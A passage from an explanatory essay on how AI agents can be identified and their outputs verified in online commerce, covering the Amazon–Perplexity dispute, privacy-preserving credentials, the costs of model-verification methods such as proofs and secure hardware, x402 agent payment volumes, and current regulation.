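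The law gives platforms only part of this power. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity had chosen not to send a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted a preliminary ban on the agent. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet runs on the user's computer, and the user's browser communicated with Amazon, rather than Perplexity's servers. On that record, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law.

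The ruling left open claims based on Amazon's terms of use, which Amazon relies on in its message to Muse users. The ruling also may not carry over to Muse, which works in a browser on a virtual machine. If that machine belongs to Meta, a court could decide that Meta is the one accessing the store. The facts about Comet are also in dispute. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

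Muse could register on an open ledger such as Ethereum without anyone's permission, but Amazon could still refuse to serve it. Open registration also lets in fake reviewers, like those who overran ERC-8004's feedback records. Using a blockchain doesn't guarantee openness either. China's five-year plan includes distributed digital identity as part of a national blockchain infrastructure.

### What sellers can piece together

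A service that receives a signed request may learn who runs the agent, who authorised it, how much it is allowed to spend and until when. A seller may need all of this for a single order, but linking requests sent to different services poses a greater risk to privacy.

Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline learns from an ordinary visit that someone looked at flights, but a detailed mandate could also reveal the medical condition and the reason for the trip.

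If an agent signs its requests to a clinic, a recruiter and an airline with the same key, a data broker that obtains all three sets of records can match them by that key. The airline's booking then adds the passenger's name to the other two sets, even if the clinic and the recruiter never asked for it. An identifier that never changes therefore works like a tracking cookie that the user can't delete.

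Using a new key for each service prevents this simple match. But if every key has a certificate naming the same operator, and that operator is one person, the certificates link the keys again.

### Proving a role without a name

Selective disclosure, which Verifiable Intent uses for payments, can keep the buyer's name out of a request. For example, a chamber of commerce might issue a credential containing the buyer's name, company, role, spending limit and expiry date.

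1. For each field $v_i$, the chamber picks a long random number $s_i$ and computes $d_i = H(s_i ‖ v_i)$.
2. It signs the list $d_1, \ldots, d_5$ and gives the workshop the signature, the fields and the random numbers.
3. The workshop's agent sends a supplier the signed list, but reveals only $v_3$, "authorised buyer", and $s_3$.
4. The supplier checks the signature, computes $H(s_3 ‖ v_3)$ and finds the result in the list.

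The supplier now knows that the chamber vouches for an authorised buyer. The random numbers keep the other fields hidden, as in any commitment. In practice the credential also contains a public key, so the agent can show that the credential is its own.

Two suppliers that compare records will still see the same list, signature and key. The chamber could issue a hundred versions of the credential, each with new random numbers and a new key, and the agent could use each version once. Suppliers then can't match the versions on their own, but the chamber can help them because it issued all hundred.

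Signature schemes such as BBS+ remove that weakness by letting the agent prove in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature on a record with the role "authorised buyer", without showing the signature. Each proof looks unrelated to the last, even to the chamber.

The details an agent reveals can still identify it. A spending limit of €2,137.50 may be unique. If the workshop's owner signs the credential, the issuer's name identifies the workshop, so the credential needs to come from an issuer with many members. Even then, revealing what the workshop makes could identify it, because it may be the only one of 5,000 members that makes bicycle trailers.

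A service may also want to ban a buyer who misbehaves. The credential can include a secret number $k$, from which the agent computes a pseudonym for each site:

$$p_{\text{site}} = H(k ‖ \text{site}).$$

The agent proves that it used the $k$ in its credential. Its pseudonym at any one supplier stays the same, so the supplier can block it or limit its orders, but different suppliers see unrelated pseudonyms. Someone who obtains several credentials gets several pseudonyms at each supplier, so the issuer has to make sure that nobody gets more than their share of credentials.

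Some products already offer part of this. The company Proof launched x401, a protocol that lets a website ask an agent for a single claim, such as the user's age, membership or signing authority, according to Biometric Update. According to the launch announcement on PYMNTS, a wallet on the user's device holds a verified legal identity, shows what the site is asking for, and signs what the user approves. But such a protocol also makes it easy to request a legal name, and websites may ask for names they don't need.

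### Why identify an agent at all?

After hearing the debates at the IETF's November meeting, Flanagan asked why anyone wants to identify agents in the first place. She gives four reasons, and each requires different information:

- Liability requires a way to find the responsible person, but perhaps only after something goes wrong. An arbitrator could hold the name in encrypted form and open it only in a dispute.
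- Better service, such as a page layout that software can read easily, requires only the fact that the visitor is an agent.
- Security requires evidence that the agent has permission for this action. As Flanagan notes, knowing which software sent a request reveals little about whether to allow it.
- Commercial interests are the least clear case. A shop that depends on advertising may want to know that an agent is buying so that it can charge for access or refuse it.

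None of the four requires every service to know the user's name on every visit. There is also a case for anonymous use. People read price lists and buy bearings with cash without showing an identity card, and sending software to do it is no more suspicious. Flanagan mentions people who need help with websites because of a disability. If a site treats all agents differently, those users may have to disclose the disability to get ordinary service.

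A buyer can also pay into escrow instead of revealing its identity. The payment gives the supplier security, and the supplier then needs only a delivery address. Anonymity is therefore easiest while the buyer is asking for quotes and hardest once a parcel has to arrive. Anonymity works badly where the possible harm is much larger than any deposit, as with a bank transfer or the purchase of a dangerous chemical.

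### Agents that don't declare themselves

Supporters of identification argue that a service can't stop abuse by agents it can't tell apart. But a rule that agents must sign their requests affects only agents that identify themselves, and a fraudster can avoid it by running an agent in an ordinary browser. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to plan for two futures, one in which agents declare themselves and one in which many don't.

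If 900 of 1,000 fraudulent orders come through ordinary browsers, a rule requiring agents to sign their requests can stop at most 100, and fewer if those fraudsters switch to browsers. A spending cap on every account applies to all 1,000. Identification also doesn't reduce the number of legitimate requests. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service to file them. Proof that each objector was a real owner would not have reduced the number of objections.

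The argument against identification also has a weakness. Amazon blocked Muse even though Muse didn't identify itself, so a large service can be detected without a label. Labels can also attract honest operators if they bring benefits, such as higher limits or fewer interruptions. They discourage operators if a shop uses them to turn agents away, since Perplexity's agent avoided a block by going without a label.

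An experiment could show how much identification helps. Several comparable shops could each apply one of three rules to agents: no identification, proof of authority under a pseudonym specific to that shop, or a verified legal name. Randomly assigning the rules to accounts within one shop would give misleading results, because fraudsters would move to the accounts with the weakest rule. The shops would have to count fraud in every channel, including ordinary browsers, and the honest orders they lost. To tell a fraud rate of 0.1% from 0.05%, they would need about 47,000 orders under each rule, and more if fraud varies between shops.

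If total fraud fell only in the shops that required names, the case for requiring them would be strong. If pseudonyms worked as well, names would matter mainly for collecting money after a dispute, and the shops could count how often they needed a name for that. If fraud just moved to browsers, it would be better to work on limits for every account.

The shops could test privacy with the same data. Researchers would receive the pseudonymous records from all the shops and try to match those belonging to the same customer, using only times, products and amounts. If they could match most customers' records, pseudonyms would protect people much less than the cryptography alone implies.

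## What verification costs and who would adopt it

Whether a shop should ask AI agents to identify themselves depends partly on what that costs, as with any other check. Advocates of cryptographic proofs point out that the proofs are quickly getting cheaper, but sceptics reply that almost nobody has bought one. The third disputed question is whether anyone will pay for these checks, and for which uses they are already cheap enough.

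The table uses the best measurements available for each method. Voting here means asking five agents instead of one.

| | Proof | Replay of a sample | Secure hardware | Signatures | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about | the model | the model | the program | who is responsible | the answer |
| Extra computing per checked answer | 41–94 times | 0.1–0.33 times | 0.01–0.64 times | almost none | 4 times |
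| Delay | 1.5–7 minutes | none, but the verdict comes later | under a second | about a millisecond | until the slowest agent replies |
| Size of the evidence | 19–500 MB | up to about 8 bytes per token | kilobytes | under a kilobyte | five answers |
| Verifier needs the weights | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Provider must cooperate | yes | usually | yes | no | no |
| The customer must assume | the checking program has no bugs and the commitment comes from a trusted source | the auditor is honest and the penalty deters cheating | the chip maker's keys are safe and nobody has opened the server | private keys are safe and issuers check names | most agents are honest and rarely make the same mistake |

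### What each check adds to a one-cent request

Suppose a request costs one cent, all of it for computing. If each check needs $k$ times as much computing as the answer, checking a share $q$ of requests adds $kq$ cents per request on average.

| Method | Every request checked | 1% of requests checked |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 41–94 cents | 0.41–0.94 cents |
| Replay | 0.1–0.33 cents | 0.001–0.0033 cents |
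| Secure hardware | 0.01–0.64 cents | no evidence about the other 99% |
| Signatures | about a millionth of a cent | no evidence about the other 99% |
| Voting | 4 cents | 0.04 cents |

The figure for signatures assumes 0.62 milliseconds on a processor core that rents for five cents an hour.

A customer can choose which 1% of replies to check by proof or replay after the replies have arrived, so the sample gives evidence about the other 99%. An enclave has to be running when the request comes in, so a provider that uses one for 1% of requests gives no evidence about the others.

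Replaying every answer takes less compute than proving one in a hundred. Anyone who can get the weights should therefore replay, which leaves proofs for closed models and for people who don't trust an auditor. Proofs also take up a lot of storage, since a service with a million requests a day would produce 19 terabytes of FlashProve proofs daily.

A proof can still be cheap in absolute terms. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request with Sable at 6.4 cents, at public GPU prices. That is small next to an €1,800 order of bearings, but the workshop has little reason to pay it. Suppose 5% of services secretly use a cheaper model, and that model spoils one extra report in 200. The expected loss per report is 0.05 × 0.005 × €1,800 = €0.45, while the proofs for a report that took 20 such requests would cost $1.28. Asking the supplier for a signed quote costs less and catches a wrong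 price whatever caused it.

Length limits proving more than price does. Ten supplier pages of 2,000 tokens each total 20,000 tokens, which is more than Sable can prove at once and about 20 times FlashProve's limit.

### Customers who care which model it was

The workshop cares about bearings and only indirectly about the model, but four other kinds of customer need to know about the model itself.

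The cheapest case is an outside evaluator checking that the model it tested is the one the public gets. At Solberg's price, proving a random sample of 300 replies to ordinary customers would cost about $19, and would probably reveal a different model if it wrote 1% of all replies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports. Under such a rule, more evaluators would have a reason to ask for this evidence.

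A regulator that permits only approved models might use proofs to enforce the rule. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, links this use to the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace AI development. Proofs can show that an approved model wrote each answer the regulator checks, but not that the provider's other chips were idle, so the regulator also needs a complete account of the hardware. Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined one approach at the 2026 workshop on assurance and verification of AI development (AViD). *AViD Workshop 2026* describes it as using memory challenges or proofs of erasure. In a scheme of this type, an inspector fills a chip's spare memory with random data, leaving no room for an undeclared model, and asks questions that the chip can answer only if it still holds the data.

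A buyer of a security review wants evidence that a capable model examined the software. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* gives the example of a developer who shows that an advanced cybersecurity model checked its library, and a less convincing example of a company that shows an AI model approved its business plan. In both cases the seller may choose the prompt. A seller could tell the model to approve the plan, or run the review 50 times and show the one clean result, and each proof would still be valid. The buyer therefore has to set the prompt and supply the random number. A review of a large program also won't fit into one proof, since Sable's limit is perhaps 1,500 lines of code.

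Parties to an international agreement have the most to lose from undetected cheating and the least trust in each other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices on a data centre's network cables that record evidence of what its chips are doing. This evidence contains business secrets and customers' data, so the inspecting side receives only signed hashes of it. The paper's online version argues that the rules China and the United States could agree on depend largely on what each can verify, and that any agreed slowdown would require verification. It also suggests that checking only totals, such as the computing used to train a model, may not be enough.

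AI developers also have a reason to use proofs even if no customer asks for them. The proofs would fail if an employee or intruder altered a model on the company's servers, so a developer can use them to guard its service.

### What practitioners found hard

FAR.AI, a research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety held the AViD workshop on 17 May 2026, with more than 100 researchers and engineers. The account of the day picks out proving which version of a model is running as both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It is more cautious about nearly everything else:

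- **Secure hardware** doesn't yet suit the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The benchmarks by Asad and Grunseid stop at eight GPUs, which together hold about 1.4 TB. Data centres would also need enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it.
- **Re-running** needs a secure and complete log of inputs and outputs to sample from, on top of a way to handle rounding differences.
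- **Sensors** that measure a chip's power use give only a coarse picture. This helps in a treaty, where each side fears leaking secrets, and a hostile state would find outside measurements harder to fake than attestations from its own data centre.
- **Installation** is a problem for any method that requires new or modified hardware in existing data centres, which adds cost, delay and new security worries.

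Workshop participants thought adoption would depend on strong guarantees of confidentiality, especially between countries. Faster provers alone won't meet this need. Data centre operators have to be sure that an inspection device doesn't send out more than it should, which is one reason the workshop discussed open-source sensor designs.

### What providers offer today

Constantin reports that Anthropic described FlashProve as "intermediate progress" at its release. Ticong writes that Anthropic has announced no integration with its commercial Claude services and that the code repository is labelled an unmaintained research artifact. According to UA.News, which relays a TechCrunch report, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. Investors are more hopeful. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, reports that the start-up Attestable announced a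 $20 million seed round on 11 August 2026, though this reflects expected demand rather than sales.

Secure hardware is further along. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. In both, the user's device checks the server's attestation before it sends data. Both are designed to keep requests to the companies' own assistants private, so they don't help a business that buys model access from someone else. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design to protect both model weights and users' data, but it is a research paper, not a service. A customer who wants attested inference for an open model can run it on a rented server with a protected GPU.

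### How much agent trade is real

Signed payments have the most visible volume. In x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a service replies to a request with a price, the agent signs a payment in stablecoins, and an intermediary called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 payment they could identify on the Base blockchain from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents. To find out how many were real purchases, they traced the money into and out of each wallet and grouped wallets with a common source of funds.

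- In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money only circulated within a closed group. Ling and colleagues call these fictitious, and they made up 54% of the value.
- In 64%, payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group. Some of these may be a legitimate platform moving its customers' money, but they don't show independent trade.
- The other 15% went to someone outside any group the researchers could identify.

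At most $20.3 million was therefore independent trade, and only about $188,000 can be shown to have reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, which differ by more than a factor of 100. Faking volume is cheap because the facilitators pay the fees, which came to about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. The catalogue's 25,163 offers on Base share only 811 recipients, of which 249 ever earned $10 or more.

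The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis is more optimistic. It counted over 138 million x402 payments on Base, 87% of them for ten cents or less. According to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, it also found that the share of wallets whose owners refilled them within 30 days rose from 70.6% to 89.3% in under a year, which it reads as a sign of lasting use. This evidence is weak, because an operator that recycles its own money also refills its wallets. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) gives about 75 million payments worth $24 million for 30 days in July. Added to Ling and colleagues' total up to June, that would far exceed 138 million, so the published counts must cover different things.

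Other networks have the same problem. In *x402-Zahlungen*, Adrian (2026) reports almost 12 million x402 payments on the XRP Ledger by 3 October, but warns that this count doesn't measure the number of users or how much they spent. The little-known tracker *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, from ASPERN, attributes 87% of the agent payments it reads to 446 addresses.

Whether or not these payments are real, they are too small to justify expensive evidence. A 6.4-cent proof would cost more than six times as much as a one-cent purchase.

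### What laws and large buyers ask for

None of the laws covered by the main reviews requires a provider to prove which model it serves. Zhou and colleagues compared their security goals with seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none of the groups covers service integrity from the customer's side.

In the EU, the AI Act's transparency duties apply from August 2026. They concern whether people know that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content, not which model produced the content. Otsuka and colleagues note that the Act classifies risks but doesn't say who is responsible when an agent exceeds its authority. They also describe the EU's digital identity wallet as designed for citizens, not agents.

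In April 2026, the United States had no federal law on AI identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper on agent identity, with five focus areas but no guidance on implementation. In February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had started an initiative on standards for agents. A White House budget office memo, M-25-21, defines categories of high-impact systems for the federal government's own use of AI. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, the documents that report a model's abilities and risks. These laws don't require verification, but a published system card is useful evidence only if the model it describes is the one in service.

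Singapore issued a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and its cybersecurity agency lists identity spoofing among the threats to agents. Japan's AI law imposes no binding obligations.

Private buyers could write their own terms. Ticong suggests they ask which commitment a proof refers to, which parts of a reply it covers, and how far the reply may depart from the model's top choices.

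### Payments first or law first

Some expect standards to spread through payments, because payment companies lose money to fraud and can refuse to process a transaction. Chip cards are a good precedent, since the card networks brought them to American shops without a law. From October 2015, they shifted the cost of counterfeit fraud to whichever side, shop or bank, hadn't adopted the chip. They could do the same for agents by making a shop bear the loss if it accepts an order without a valid mandate. Signatures cost almost nothing. wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* reports that Stripe is working on agent payments, as are Google, Visa and Mastercard.

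This argument is convincing for identity and permission but doesn't extend to verifying which model ran. If the research agent's operator swaps in a cheaper model, the payment is still valid and the card network loses nothing. The workshop takes the loss and, as Zhou and colleagues found, can't adopt any cryptographic or hardware protection without the provider's help. An honest provider gains little from offering proofs that customers don't ask for, and a dishonest one has good reason to avoid them.

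Others therefore argue that such evidence won't appear unless the law requires it. But a legislature can sensibly require only what works, and a rule requiring a proof for every answer would today exclude nearly every agent, since none of the published provers handles long texts. A more modest rule could require providers to publish a commitment to each model they release and keep logs that an auditor can sample. The commitment would be a small burden, since FlashProve prepares one in under an hour. It wouldn't prove anything about a particular answer, but evaluators, courts and inspectors could all refer to the same commitment later.

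Apple and Google built their attested services to reassure users about privacy, though no payment network or law demanded it. Anthropic built FlashProve before any customer could require it. Providers may voluntarily adopt more checks, especially ones that also protect them from intruders. But the customers who most need a check are those whose provider doesn't want to offer one. A law, or a buyer large enough to take its business elsewhere, seems more likely to help them than a card network, which has no reason to ask which model wrote a report on bearings.
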